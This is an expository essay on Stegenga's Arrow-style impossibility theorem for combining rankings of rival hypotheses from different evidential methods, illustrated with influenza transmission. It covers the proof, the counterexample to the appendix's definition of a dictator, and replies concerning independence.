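# Arrow-style impossibility theorems for combining evidence, and the replies to them

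## Ranking rival hypotheses by several methods

Arrow-style impossibility theorems in the philosophy of science concern cases in which several kinds of evidence bear on the same question but support different answers. They show that no procedure for merging rankings of the answers can have all of a short list of desirable properties. They are modeled on a theorem about voting that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. In *An impossibility theorem for amalgamating evidence*, Stegenga (2011) replaced Arrow's voters with scientific methods and the options they vote on with rival hypotheses.

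Stegenga's opening example is how influenza passes from one person to another. The virus might spread by direct contact between people (the contact hypothesis), on large droplets from coughs and sneezes (the droplet hypothesis), or on tiny particles that travel large distances (the airborne hypothesis). Researchers can investigate which is right using the pattern of outbreaks, controlled experiments on animals, mathematical models of transmission, and the experience of clinicians.

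The methods disagree about how influenza spreads. Stegenga (2009), in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, went through the evidence in more detail, but with two routes instead of three, airborne and contact, counting large droplets as contact. Clinicians tended to reject the airborne route because virtually no influenza outbreak had shown the wide dispersion that other airborne viruses produce, and because nurses and doctors almost never caught the disease from patients unless they had cared for them closely. Virologists and occupational health experts pointed to other evidence. On an airliner that sat on the ground for several hours, one sick passenger infected many others, and investigators who mapped the cases by seat took the map as evidence of airborne spread. In the 1960s, researchers had prisoners breathe influenza through filters of varying porosity. The results, though interpreted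 in different ways, suggested that the virus could be airborne. Models based on the number of virus particles in a sneeze, how droplets shrink in the air and how far particles travel gave the airborne route a relatively high probability. Animal studies were mixed, although Stegenga also lists animal experiments among the support for the airborne route.

That account is from 2009 and is relevant here for the pattern of disagreement, not the virology. The same pattern appeared again with Covid-19. Begun (2025), in *Explaining Multimodal Evidence*, recalls that the World Health Organization judged in March 2020 that the new virus spread mainly by contact and droplets, whereas epidemiologists now agree almost universally that fine airborne particles are a major route. Health agencies had to give advice before the evidence had settled, which is one reason to want a rule for combining conflicting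 evidence.

### Methods, rankings and profiles

A method is one way of getting evidence. Stegenga (2012), in *Rerum Concordia Discors*, calls this a "mode" and describes it as a type of evidence, a technique or a study design. Chemical assays, animal studies and human trials of a drug are three methods. Repeating the same animal experiment does not add another method.

Between such clear cases, the boundary is hard to draw. Methods might count as different when they rest on different theories, but epidemiologists treat case-control studies and randomised trials as different designs without any obvious difference in theory behind them. Methods might instead count as different when they rest on different background assumptions, but even two runs of one experiment differ in some assumption, such as that the change in the moon's gravity since Tuesday makes no difference, and any two methods probably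 share a few. Stegenga leans towards considering only the doubtful assumptions, but concedes that nobody has a general test for which assumptions are doubtful. The theorem does not depend on an answer, since it needs only some fixed list of methods. Applications may depend on one, because the number of methods can change with whether somebody enters ferrets and guinea pigs as one method or two.

A ranking orders the hypotheses by how well one method's evidence supports them. It may contain ties, but it must cover every pair of hypotheses and be transitive, so if contact is at least as well supported as droplet, and droplet is at least as well supported as airborne, then contact is at least as well supported as airborne. Three hypotheses allow 13 rankings. Six have no ties, three have a tie for first place, three have a tie for last, and one ties all three. On the 2009 account, clinical experience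 supports airborne least and does little to separate contact from droplet, so its natural ranking ties contact and droplet for first place.

Stegenga leaves open which theory of evidence produces the ranking. The simplest recipe uses likelihoods. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, which is a different thing from the probability that the hypothesis is true. Write $e_i$ for the evidence from method $i$, and $H_1 \succeq_i H_2$ for "method $i$'s evidence supports $H_1$ at least as well as $H_2$". Then:

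$$H_1 \succeq_i H_2 \iff p(e_i \mid H_1) \ge p(e_i \mid H_2)$$

A Bayesian, who treats evidence as something that shifts the probabilities of hypotheses, may prefer to rank hypotheses by the size of the shift. On the difference measure, one of several such measures:

$$H_1 \succeq_i H_2 \iff p(H_1 \mid e_i) - p(H_1) \ge p(H_2 \mid e_i) - p(H_2)$$

Here $p(H)$ is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence comes in (its prior) and $p(H \mid e_i)$ is its probability afterwards.

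The two measures can disagree about the same data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pattern of outbreaks has probability 0.30 if the contact hypothesis is true, 0.20 if droplet is, and 0.05 if airborne is. Contact then ranks first by likelihood, droplet second and airborne last. Now suppose the three hypotheses started with probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, with no fourth possibility. Bayes' theorem multiplies each prior by its likelihood and divides by the total, 0.165, so the new probabilities are about 0.18, 0.73 and 0.09. Contact has gained 0.08 and droplet has gained 0.13, so droplet is the best-supported hypothesis on the difference measure. Whoever draws up the rankings should therefore choose one measure of support beforehand, because otherwise an apparent conflict between two methods may be only a conflict between two measures.

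A profile is a list of rankings, one from each method. With three methods and three hypotheses there are $13^3 = 2{,}197$ possible profiles, the figure that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives for three voters and three options. A combination rule is a function that turns every admissible profile into an overall verdict on the hypotheses. So the same profile must always yield the same verdict, and the rule must cover even admissible profiles that nobody has yet encountered.

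Stegenga applies the notion to any way of weighing diverse evidence. This includes statistical meta-analysis, which averages the numerical results of similar studies, and the consensus conferences that doctors hold. The theorem covers only rules that take rankings alone as input and produce a ranking.

### From voters to methods

Arrow asked which procedures could turn individual people's preference rankings into one ranking for the group. Earlier writers had mostly studied particular voting methods one at a time. Arrow instead listed requirements and asked which procedures met them. He showed that with at least two voters and three options, no procedure can meet five requirements that each seem modest on their own. Stated informally, the procedure must accept whatever rankings the voters hold, always return a ranking, respect unanimous preferences, compare two options only by how the voters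 rank those two, and avoid making one voter a dictator.

Stegenga's analogy matches the parts of the voting problem to the parts of the evidence problem one by one.

| Voting | Evidence |
|---|---|
| One voter | One method |
| All the voters | All the relevant methods |
| A voter prefers one option to another | A method's evidence supports one hypothesis more than another |
| A voter's preference ranking | The ranking of hypotheses from one method |
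| Voting procedure (Arrow's "social welfare function") | Combination rule (Stegenga's "amalgamation function") |
| The group's preference ranking | The overall ranking of hypotheses by support |

Arrow's proof holds for any lists of rankings, whatever the rankings are about, but the reasons for accepting his requirements concerned people. Lehtinen (2013), in *On the Impossibility of Amalgamating Evidence*, lists several ways in which methods differ from voters. A scientist has to decide which methods to include, which already involves judging their worth, whereas an election organiser does not have to judge which voters are relevant because eligible voters turn up on their own. Methods also have no right to an equal say, as voters do. Finally, a researcher can go back to a method and re-examine what it found, while an election yields its information only once.

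Begun doubts whether methods produce rankings at all. A study of how much virus infected patients cough into the air does not by itself rank the routes of transmission. Someone first has to add how the particles disperse and how much virus it takes to infect a person, and the same measurement could count for or against the airborne route depending on those figures. In the influenza case, the mathematical models add this information, so they already contain the results of other methods. In the voting analogy, such a model looks like a voter who has read several of the other ballots. The analogy can still hold if someone can extract a ranking from each method, but then much of the scientific work lies in extracting the rankings, before any rule combines them.

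### A cycle among three methods

The Marquis de Condorcet found the simplest form of the problem in 1785, long before Arrow, when he showed that majority voting can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. Stegenga shows that the same cycle can arise when methods take the place of voters. The rankings below are invented, and they apply Stegenga's pattern to the influenza hypotheses.

| Method | First | Second | Last |
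|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak patterns | Contact | Droplet | Airborne |
| Animal experiments | Droplet | Airborne | Contact |
| Mathematical models | Airborne | Contact | Droplet |

If we compare the hypotheses in pairs and follow the majority of methods each time, contact beats droplet by two to one, on outbreak patterns and models. Droplet beats airborne by two to one, on outbreak patterns and animal experiments. Transitivity then requires contact to beat airborne, but airborne beats contact by two to one, on animal experiments and models. The majority's comparisons therefore form a cycle, even though each method's own ranking is transitive.

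Therefore, whichever hypothesis a review panel puts first, two of the three methods rank another above it. Two rank airborne above contact, two rank droplet above airborne, and two rank contact above droplet. A panel can still reach a verdict by comparing two hypotheses and then comparing the winner with the third, but the verdict depends on which pair it compares first. If it starts with contact and droplet, contact wins and then loses to airborne. If it starts with droplet and airborne, droplet wins and then loses to contact.

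Stegenga concludes that no rule using only these rankings can determine a best-confirmed hypothesis. This seems a little too quick, because the argument relies entirely on majorities and so counts only against majority rule. Every hypothesis here comes first once, second once and last once, so another rule could declare a three-way tie, which is a legitimate ranking and the obvious one in this case. An argument like Arrow's is needed to show that the difficulty extends beyond majority rule.

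The influenza evidence, as Stegenga described it in 2009, does not form a cycle. If clinical experience and outbreak patterns put airborne last, models and animal experiments put it first, and none of the four separates contact from droplet, majority comparison gives a three-way tie. For three methods to produce a cycle, each hypothesis must be ranked first by one method, second by another and third by the remaining one. Lehtinen points out that anyone free to choose the number of methods can remove the cycle. Suppose the outbreak patterns in such a cycle rank contact first, droplet second and airborne last. If two more methods with that ranking are added, contact beats droplet by four to one, droplet beats airborne by four to one, and contact beats airborne by three to two. Whether the additions are two new methods or the old one counted three times is the same question that arose with ferrets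 and guinea pigs.

### Four scales of measurement

A ranking discards the distances between hypotheses. Lehtinen gives a cycle with the same structure but adds scores, and one method scores the three hypotheses 1, 0.9 and 0. The first two are almost level and the third is far behind, but the ranking records only their order. How much information the scores add beyond that order depends on their scale.

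- On an **ordinal** scale only the order means anything. Finishing places in a race are like this: the winner may have won by a stride or by a lap.
- On an **interval** scale, which economists usually call cardinal, differences mean something as well. The rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the rise from 20 to 30. The zero is a convention, though, so 20 degrees is not twice as warm as 10 (in Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 68 and 50).
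- A **ratio** scale has a real zero, and only the unit is a convention. Ten kilograms of flour is twice five kilograms, and it stays twice as much in pounds.
- On an **absolute** scale even the unit is fixed, as when someone counts the eggs in a basket. Stegenga puts probabilities here too.

One can always convert a richer scale into a poorer one, as a judge does when turning race times into places, but one can't recover the times from the places. Stegenga uses "absolute measures" of support more loosely than the strict sense above, to include likelihood ratios and differences in probability as opposed to bare rankings. "Cardinal evidence" here likewise means evidence whose strength is measured on any scale that gives more than an order.

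Likelihoods are cardinal evidence. In the invented outbreak example, they were 0.30 for contact, 0.20 for droplet and 0.05 for airborne. Dividing one likelihood by another gives a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favours one hypothesis over its rival. The ratio is 6 for contact against airborne but only 1.5 for contact against droplet, and the ranking preserves neither figure. Stegenga still builds the theorem on rankings, arguing that much of empirical science cannot supply exact likelihoods. Critics answer that such numbers remove the problem where researchers have them, but this also requires the numbers from different methods to be comparable. Two sets of scores can each be on an interval scale and still have no meaningful sum, like marks from a harsh teacher and a lenient one.

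## The impossibility theorem for evidence and its proof

Majority comparison fails to produce a ranking when the majorities form a cycle, but it is only one possible rule. With three methods and three hypotheses, a rule assigns one of 13 rankings to each of 2,197 profiles, so there are $13^{2197}$ possible rules, a number with 2,448 digits. According to Stegenga's theorem, none of them has all the properties he lists.

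### The conditions

The theorem assumes a finite set of at least three hypotheses and at least two methods, numbered 1 to $n$. As before, $H_1 \succeq_i H_2$ means that method $i$'s evidence supports $H_1$ at least as well as $H_2$. The strict sign, $H_1 \succ_i H_2$, means that $H_1 \succeq_i H_2$ holds but $H_2 \succeq_i H_1$ does not. If both hold, method $i$ ties the two hypotheses, written $H_1 \sim_i H_2$. Signs without an index describe the overall ranking that the rule returns.

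- Unrestricted domain: the rule returns a verdict for every possible profile of rankings.
- Ordered output: the verdict is always a ranking, so it covers every pair of hypotheses and is transitive.
- Unanimity: in any profile, if $H_1 \succ_i H_2$ for every method $i$, then $H_1 \succ H_2$.
- Independence: if every method orders $H_1$ and $H_2$ the same way in one profile as in another (the first above, the second above, or a tie), then the rule also orders them the same way in both.
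- Non-dictatorship: there is no method $i$ such that, in every profile and for every pair of hypotheses, $H_1 \succ_i H_2$ guarantees $H_1 \succ H_2$.

The theorem is that no rule meets all five conditions. Stegenga counts four because he builds the unrestricted domain into his definition of a rule. The version of non-dictatorship used here is Arrow's. The theorem fails with the different version in Stegenga's appendix, as a counterexample after the proof will show.

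The strict signs in unanimity are necessary. If the condition required only that $H_1 \succeq H_2$ whenever every method has $H_1 \succeq_i H_2$, then a rule that declared all the hypotheses tied, whatever the evidence, would satisfy every condition on the list.

Independence links one profile to another. Suppose outbreak patterns rank contact above airborne, while animal experiments and mathematical models rank airborne above contact. The rule must then order contact and airborne the same way wherever the three methods place droplet. The theorem is about rules for handling all profiles. Independence does not constrain a panel that will only ever face one profile, and such a panel can always satisfy unanimity, for instance by copying the ranking of any one method.

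The requirement of two methods only sets aside a trivial case. If there is a single method, unanimity already makes it a dictator.

### The proof

Stegenga adapts the first proof in Geanakoplos's *Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (2005), which is about voters. Arrow originally proved the theorem by finding a voter who could decide some question and then showing that this voter was a dictator. Geanakoplos instead looks for a voter who can move an option from the very bottom of the group's ranking to the very top, which shortens both steps.

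The proof strategy is to assume that a rule meets every condition except non-dictatorship, and then find the dictator. The illustrations below use three methods and the three influenza hypotheses, with invented rankings. The argument is the same for more methods or more hypotheses.

#### Step 1: extreme hypotheses stay extreme

A hypothesis is extreme in a ranking if it ranks strictly above all the others or strictly below all of them. If the airborne hypothesis is extreme in every method's ranking, first in some and last in others, then it must also be extreme in the overall ranking.

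| Method | Original profile | Altered profile |
|---|---|---|
| Outbreak patterns | Contact, droplet, airborne | Droplet, contact, airborne |
| Animal experiments | Airborne, contact, droplet | Airborne, droplet, contact |
| Mathematical models | Airborne, droplet, contact | Airborne, droplet, contact |

Suppose that, in the original profile, the rule puts airborne in the middle or ties it with another hypothesis. Then one of the other two hypotheses ranks at least as high as airborne, and the other ranks no higher than airborne. Say that contact $\succeq$ airborne and airborne $\succeq$ droplet.

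Now alter the profile by lifting droplet above contact wherever it is not there already. Because airborne sits at one end of each ranking, contact and droplet are always on the same side of it, and they can change places without passing it. Every method therefore still compares airborne with contact as it did before, and likewise airborne with droplet. By independence, the rule must still return contact $\succeq$ airborne and airborne $\succeq$ droplet, so by transitivity contact $\succeq$ droplet. But every method now ranks droplet above contact, and unanimity requires droplet $\succ$ contact. The two contradict each other, so airborne can't have been in the middle. (If droplet had been the hypothesis above airborne and contact the one below, the same argument works with contact lifted above droplet.)

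This result is already odd, because no rule of this kind can rank a hypothesis in the middle when some methods rank it best and the rest rank it worst.

#### Step 2: a pivotal method exists

The proof starts with a profile in which every method ranks airborne last, so airborne is last overall by unanimity. Airborne then moves from last place to first in one method's ranking at a time, while contact and droplet stay in their existing order. Once every method ranks airborne first, it is first overall by unanimity.

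Step 1 applies at every stage, so airborne is always either first or last overall. At some stage, therefore, a change in a single method's ranking must move it from last to first. Stegenga calls that method pivotal for the hypothesis. Which method it is depends on the rule. Here, suppose it is animal experiments.

| Profile | Airborne in outbreak patterns | Airborne in animal experiments | Airborne in models | Airborne overall |
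|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Last | Last | Last | Last |
| I | First | Last | Last | Last |
| II | First | First | Last | First |
| End | First | First | First | First |

The order of contact and droplet does not affect this. Two profiles with the same pattern of firsts and lasts for airborne contain the same comparisons of airborne with contact and with droplet. So, by independence, airborne has the same place in both overall rankings.

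#### Step 3: the pivotal method dictates over the other pair

Next, we show that animal experiments determine the overall order of contact and droplet. The hardest case is a profile in which animal experiments rank contact above droplet and both other methods rank droplet above contact. By independence, their overall order does not depend on where the methods rank airborne, so we can place airborne wherever it helps.

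| Method | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak patterns | Airborne | Droplet | Contact |
| Animal experiments | Contact | Airborne | Droplet |
| Mathematical models | Droplet | Contact | Airborne |

Outbreak patterns favour airborne over contact, and the other two methods favour contact, as in profile I. Airborne was last overall in profile I, so contact $\succ$ airborne here too. Outbreak patterns and animal experiments favour airborne over droplet, and the models favour droplet, as in profile II. Airborne was first overall in profile II, so airborne $\succ$ droplet here. By transitivity, contact $\succ$ droplet, although two of the three methods rank droplet above contact.

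If the other methods had tied contact with droplet, or agreed with animal experiments, nothing in the argument would change. Nor would it if animal experiments had put droplet above contact: swapping the two names gives droplet $\succ$ contact. So whenever animal experiments rank one of the two strictly above the other, the rule does the same. (The profile in the table is a majority cycle of the kind Condorcet found, running in the opposite direction from the earlier example.)

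#### Step 4: it is the same method throughout

So far the proof has shown only that animal experiments dictate between contact and droplet. Repeating steps 2 and 3 for contact gives a method that dictates between droplet and airborne, and repeating them for droplet gives a method that dictates between airborne and contact. Together with animal experiments, these might be three different methods, or two.

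Suppose animal experiments dictate the verdict on two pairs, contact versus droplet and droplet versus airborne, while outbreak patterns dictate the verdict on airborne versus contact. If animal experiments rank contact first, droplet second and airborne last, and outbreak patterns rank airborne above contact, then the overall verdict is contact $\succ$ droplet, droplet $\succ$ airborne and airborne $\succ$ contact. This is a cycle, which ordered output forbids. Some profile produces such a cycle whenever the three pairs do not all have the same dictator. If one method dictates over all three pairs, no cycle arises, because that method's own ranking is transitive. One method therefore dictates over every pair, which makes it a dictator in Arrow's sense.

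Geanakoplos finishes the proof differently, and perhaps more simply. Only the ranking from animal experiments changed between profiles I and II, but the overall order of airborne and contact reversed. If another method were the dictator over that pair, the overall order would have stayed the same, because that method's ranking did not change. So animal experiments must be the dictator over that pair too.

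The proof uses unanimity only in steps 1 and 2. It uses independence in steps 1, 2 and 3 to carry verdicts from one profile to another, and transitivity to complete steps 1, 3 and 4. It needs the unrestricted domain throughout, because it repeatedly rearranges the hypotheses and the rule must accept every profile that results.

### Why two hypotheses escape

If there are only two hypotheses and at least two methods, majority rule meets all the conditions. It ranks $H_1$ above $H_2$ if more methods favour $H_1$ than favour $H_2$, and it declares a tie if the numbers are equal. It gives an output for every profile, and that output is always transitive because a cycle needs at least three hypotheses. It respects unanimity. Independence holds automatically because there is no third hypothesis that could affect the ranking. No method is a dictator, since if one method favours $H_1$ and all the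 others favour $H_2$, majority rule does not rank $H_1$ above $H_2$.

The proof fails at step 1 if there are only two hypotheses. Suppose the hypotheses are contact and airborne, and there are only two methods: outbreak patterns, which favour contact, and animal experiments, which favour airborne. Airborne is extreme in both rankings, but majority rule produces a tie, so airborne is not extreme in the combined ranking. To derive a contradiction, step 1 needs one hypothesis ranked at or above airborne and a different one ranked at or below it, but contact is the only other hypothesis.

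In *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, the philosopher Samir Okasha (2011) considers how much this helps with the choice between scientific theories. He observes that the examples favoured by Thomas Kuhn, the historian of scientific revolutions, tend to have two sides, such as oxygen against phlogiston. But Okasha thinks that much ordinary science involves more than two theories. Researchers who find a correlation between $x$ and $y$ usually have to consider at least three explanations: $x$ causes $y$, $y$ causes $x$, or something else causes both. A statistician who estimates a number between 0 and 1 has infinitely many hypotheses to compare.

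The number of hypotheses also depends on how finely the question is divided. Stegenga counted large droplets as contact in 2009, which leaves only two influenza hypotheses, so the impossibility does not arise. A panel could merge hypotheses in the same way to escape the theorem, but then it could not rank contact against droplet, which may be what it wanted to know.

### Ties and the definition of a dictator

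In his appendix, Stegenga defines non-dictatorship by an equation. Write $F$ for the rule. His condition says that there is no method $i$ for which

$$F(\succeq_1, \ldots, \succeq_n) = \succeq_i \quad \text{for all profiles.}$$

On this definition a dictator is a method whose entire ranking, ties included, is always the output. That is a much more demanding description than Arrow's, so far fewer methods fit it, and the condition that forbids dictators becomes correspondingly weaker. It is too weak for the theorem, as the following rule shows: follow method 1, and where method 1 has a tie, let method 2 break it. Formally,

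$$H_1 \succeq H_2 \iff H_1 \succ_1 H_2, \ \text{or} \ \big(H_1 \sim_1 H_2 \ \text{and} \ H_1 \succeq_2 H_2\big)$$

Newspapers often rank countries at the Olympics this way, by gold medals, with silvers breaking ties. The result is always a ranking, because method 1 sorts the hypotheses into tiers and method 2 sorts them within each tier. The rule accepts every profile. It respects unanimity, since if all methods put one hypothesis strictly above another, method 1 does too, and the rule follows method 1. It also meets independence, because the order of any two hypotheses depends only on how methods 1 and 2 order those two.

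One profile shows that the rule has no dictator in the appendix's sense, that is, no method whose ranking is always the output. Let method 1 be clinical experience, which ties contact and droplet and puts airborne last. Suppose that method 2, the mathematical models, and any further methods all rank airborne first, contact second and droplet last. The rule then returns contact first, droplet second and airborne last. This differs from the clinical ranking, which has a tie, and from all the others, which put airborne first.

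The rule meets unrestricted domain, ordered output, unanimity, independence and the appendix's version of non-dictatorship, so the theorem is false as the appendix states it. Changing the sign in unanimity would not make the theorem true, because the tie-breaking rule satisfies both the strict and weak versions.

The error is only in the definition of a dictator, and with Arrow's definition the theorem holds and the proof needs no change. Step 3 of the proof starts from a method that ranks one hypothesis strictly above another and shows that the rule must agree. No step covers what the rule does when that method has a tie. The proof therefore establishes a dictator in Arrow's sense, which is also the sense Geanakoplos uses, and clinical experience is such a dictator under the tie-breaking rule. Stegenga's informal wording, that no method should always trump all the others, is closer to Arrow's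 definition than to Stegenga's own equation.

The two definitions differ only because a method may rank some hypotheses as tied. If no method had ties, the output would match the whole ranking of any method whose strict preferences always prevailed. But ties are not unusual in this setting, as the clinical evidence on influenza shows.

Okasha draws the same distinction in discussing theory choice and calls the more extreme kind of dictator a "strong dictator". A scientist might let fit with the data settle every comparison it can and use simplicity only to break ties. Okasha calls this a serial dictatorship and notes that it meets the remaining conditions. The corrected theorem therefore excludes rules that consult every method in a fixed order, as well as rules that discard all the evidence except one method's. Anyone who uses the theorem against a rule of the first kind has to explain what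 is wrong with letting one method always come first.

### What Stegenga claims, and related theorems

Stegenga describes his result as a no-go theorem, which rules out a combination of properties and so "directs our attention to assessing the general plausibility of its axioms". The theorem applies wherever its conditions hold, and he argues that they hold often but not always in empirical science, though he leaves a thorough defence of that claim for later work. He does not conclude that scientists cannot combine evidence. Lehtinen doubts that even Stegenga's modest aim succeeds, because he thinks proving such a theorem "directs attention to irrelevant issues".

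Stegenga treats the restriction to rankings as part of independence. Suppose one method's likelihood for droplet falls from 0.20 to 0.01, while its likelihood for contact stays at 0.30 and the rest of the evidence is unchanged. The method still ranks contact above droplet, so the rule must order the two hypotheses as before. Stegenga accepts that his theorem would not apply to a rule that used the likelihoods themselves.

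Okasha replaces Arrow's voters with the criteria that Kuhn thought scientists use to judge theories: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Each criterion ranks the rival theories, and a rule has to combine the rankings. Kuhn had argued that many rules are acceptable and no single one is correct, because scientists can reasonably weigh the criteria in different ways. Okasha points out that Arrow's theorem threatens a worse result, since no rule meets all of Arrow's conditions. He tries to avoid this result by using richer information than rankings.

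Zwart and Franssen's *An impossibility theorem for verisimilitude* (2007) has only two voters. They are two ways of ranking theories by closeness to the truth when the theories may be false, and each comes from a different tradition. The content ordering ranks theories higher if they have more content, and the likeness ordering ranks them higher if they describe a world more like the real one. Suppose it is both raining and windy. "It is neither raining nor windy" has more content than "it is not both raining and windy", so it is higher in the content ordering. The second claim is higher in the likeness ordering because it allows for a world in which it is raining or windy but not both.

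Arrow's theorem does not settle this case directly, because Zwart and Franssen prove that some combinations of a content ranking and a likeness ranking never occur, so a rule need not handle every profile. They therefore check 27 combinations of verdicts, since there are three kinds of disagreement over a pair of sentences and three possible verdicts on each. Every combination that avoids contradiction makes either content or likeness a dictator. Their result is useful for the evidence case because it shows that removing some profiles does not necessarily remove the impossibility.

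In *An Arrovian Impossibility Theorem for the Epistemology of Disagreement*, Jones (2012) again makes the voters people, but they rank attitudes to a claim, such as belief, disbelief and suspension of judgement. A theist and an atheist might both think agnosticism more plausible than the other's view. The theist then ranks belief first, suspension second and disbelief last, and the atheist has the reverse order. Jones asks what two such people should do if they have much the same evidence and are about equally good at judging it. Some philosophers hold that each should always move towards the other, and that the right response depends only on their opinions, not directly on the evidence behind them. Using a version of Geanakoplos's proof, Jones argues that nobody can consistently hold both views and accept independence. He keeps independence and concludes that the two views cannot both be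 true. Stegenga uses essentially the same mathematics, but treats independence as the most troublesome of his conditions and allows that it may have exceptions.

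## Should the ranking of two hypotheses ignore the others?

Stegenga points out that independence combines two requirements. A rule that ranks two hypotheses must ignore all the others, and it must use only the order in which each method ranks those two. A panel that multiplies likelihoods rejects the second requirement, but it may still think that the droplet hypothesis has no bearing on how contact transmission ranks against airborne transmission. The requirement to ignore other hypotheses therefore needs its own defence.

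### Adding a hypothesis to the list

Stegenga defends this condition with rival models of the solar system. In the heliocentric model, the planets circle the sun. In the epicyclic model, they move on small circles whose centres travel around larger ones, and in the eccentric model they follow circles centred some way from the Earth. Suppose a combination rule ranks heliocentric first, epicyclic second and eccentric last, and someone then adds a "blue cheese model". Stegenga allows the rule to rank the new model anywhere, even second, but adding it should not move the eccentric model from last to first and the heliocentric model to the bottom.

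This seems hard to dispute, but Stegenga also gives a case in which a new hypothesis appears to reverse the order of two older ones. Ecologists have long known that an ecosystem's biodiversity is correlated with its productivity, but not which causes which. Suppose they know of one mechanism by which biodiversity could raise productivity, with a probability of 0.6, and one by which productivity could raise biodiversity, with a probability of 0.4. Then someone thinks of a second mechanism by which biodiversity could raise productivity. There is no new evidence, so the total probability that biodiversity raises productivity should stay at 0.6. If the two mechanisms for this are equally plausible, each gets 0.3. The original mechanism was more probable than its rival, at 0.6 to 0.4, and is now less probable, at 0.3 to 0.4.

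Stegenga answers that nobody should have given the original mechanism the full 0.6. Researchers keep thinking of new mechanisms, so they should reserve some probability for those nobody has proposed yet. Philosophers call a hypothesis that covers all the unlisted explanations a catch-all. In a medical example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic*, doctors who discover a new disease can list it as a possible cause of their patients' symptoms, instead of leaving it in the catch-all.

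Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original mechanism starts with a plausibility of 0.35, and researchers reserve another 0.25 for mechanisms not yet proposed that run in the same direction. The rival starts at 0.30, with 0.10 reserved. If a new mechanism is then given 0.20 of the reserved 0.25, the two older mechanisms stay at 0.35 and 0.30, so their order doesn't change. This works only if researchers have reserved enough, and it is hard to see how they could estimate the plausibility of ideas that nobody has had.

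A simpler reason not to worry about the example is that its figures are probabilities, whereas the theorem is about rankings by support. Inventing a mechanism does not change how probable the existing data are given either older mechanism, so a method that ranks hypotheses by likelihood would order the two older mechanisms as before.

### Two profiles over the same hypotheses

Lehtinen objects that these examples have nothing to do with Arrow's condition. He accepts that Stegenga defines independence correctly and uses it correctly in the proof. But the blue cheese model and the second mechanism add hypotheses to the list, whereas Arrow's condition compares two profiles over a fixed list. Economists call conditions about lengthening or shortening the list choice-consistency conditions. Lehtinen adds that many writers confuse the two kinds of condition, and cites Ray's 1973 proof that they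 are logically independent, which means that an argument for one is not by itself an argument for the other.

He is right that the examples prove less than Stegenga needs, but a further assumption narrows the gap. Suppose there are two profiles over A, B and C, and each method orders A and B the same way in both. Before anyone had thought of C, a panel for each profile would have had the same rankings of A and B and nothing else to go on, so a rule that also covers shorter lists would have given both panels the same verdict. If adding a hypothesis never changes the order of the old ones, both panels keep that verdict after C is added, as Arrow's independence condition requires. But the argument needs this last premise to hold without exception, and the blue cheese model shows at most that it holds when the added hypothesis is ridiculous.

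A rule can satisfy Arrow's independence condition for lists of any fixed length and still reorder hypotheses when another is added. For example, a rule might copy the ranking from outbreak patterns when there are three hypotheses and the ranking from animal experiments when there are four. It satisfies independence in both cases, but adding a fourth hypothesis can reverse the order of the first three.

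### A reversal under the Borda count

The Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda described in 1781, violates Arrow's independence condition. Each hypothesis earns points for its place in each method's ranking, and the totals determine the overall order. With three hypotheses, first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and last place 0, and five methods are enough to produce a violation.

| | Three methods rank | Two methods rank | A's points | B's points | C's points |
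|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original profile | A, B, C | B, C, A | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Altered profile | A, B, C | B, A, C | 8 | 7 | 0 |

In the original profile, B wins by 7 to 6. Suppose new data lead two of the methods to place C last instead of second. A now wins by 8 to 7, although the same three methods favour A over B as before. A hospital that could afford precautions against only one of A and B would have to switch from B to A because two methods had lowered C in their rankings.

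The original profile also shows that adding a hypothesis can reverse the ranking of two others. With only A and B on the list, and 1 point for first place and 0 for second, A beats B by 3 to 2. If someone then proposes C and the methods rank it as in the original profile, B wins. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Arrow impossibility theorem* describes reversals caused by a third option as paradoxes and says that independence eliminates them.

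### Does independence throw away transitivity?

In *Connecting and Resolving Sen's and Arrow's Theorems* (1998), the mathematician Donald Saari argued that ignoring the other options discards too much information. He compared a rule that satisfies independence to a set of committees, one for each pair of options, that never talk to each other. The committee for A and B knows only how each voter orders A and B, so neither it nor any other committee can tell whether the voters' preferences come from transitive rankings.

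His example uses Condorcet's rankings, with methods in place of voters. One method ranks A, B, C, another ranks B, C, A, and a third ranks C, A, B. In a second set of three methods, each method's verdicts form a cycle. Two of them favour A over B, B over C and C over A, and the third favours the opposite in each case. Both sets give the same counts: A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. The cycle is a fair summary of the second set, because two of its three methods have that cycle. Majority rule uses only the counts, so it must also return the cycle for the first set, where every method is consistent.

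Saari extends the argument about majority rule to every rule that satisfies independence and has no dictator. He concludes that Arrow's theorem is fairly harmless, because independence allows only rules that could equally be applied to voters with incoherent preferences, and nobody should expect such rules to give coherent results.

Rizza (2014), in *Arrow's theorem and theory choice*, brings this complaint to the philosophy of science. Okasha had tried to escape the theorem by using inputs richer than rankings. Rizza replies that the problem is independence, which makes the rule ignore information the rankings already contain. A ranking of three theories contains more information than three unconnected comparisons, because it also shows which theory lies between the other two. Rizza thinks it inconsistent for scientists to choose criteria for judging theories and then ignore part of the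 rankings those criteria produce. He argues that they should give up independence, and that the theorem is then no longer a threat.

Rizza mentions one replacement that lets the overall order of any three theories depend on how the criteria rank all three. If there are only three theories, this excludes nothing, since two profiles that agree on all three are identical. Rizza calls the general version trivial. He prefers a condition of Saari's, under which the overall order of A and B may depend on how each ranking orders them and how many options it places between them.

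The Borda count satisfies that condition. A method that ranks A directly above B gives A one point more than B, and each hypothesis ranked between them adds another point to the gap. In the original profile, three methods put A ahead by one point each and two put B ahead by two points each, so B wins four to three. Saari reports that, among rules that award points by place, only the Borda count satisfies this condition together with unanimity and equal treatment of the voters.

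Saari's mathematics is sound, but it does not show that independence is a bad norm for evidence. A panel already knows that all its rankings are transitive, because it admits only transitive ones. Independence requires the panel to disregard C's position when it compares A with B, and that is a loss only if C's position reveals something about how A compares with B.

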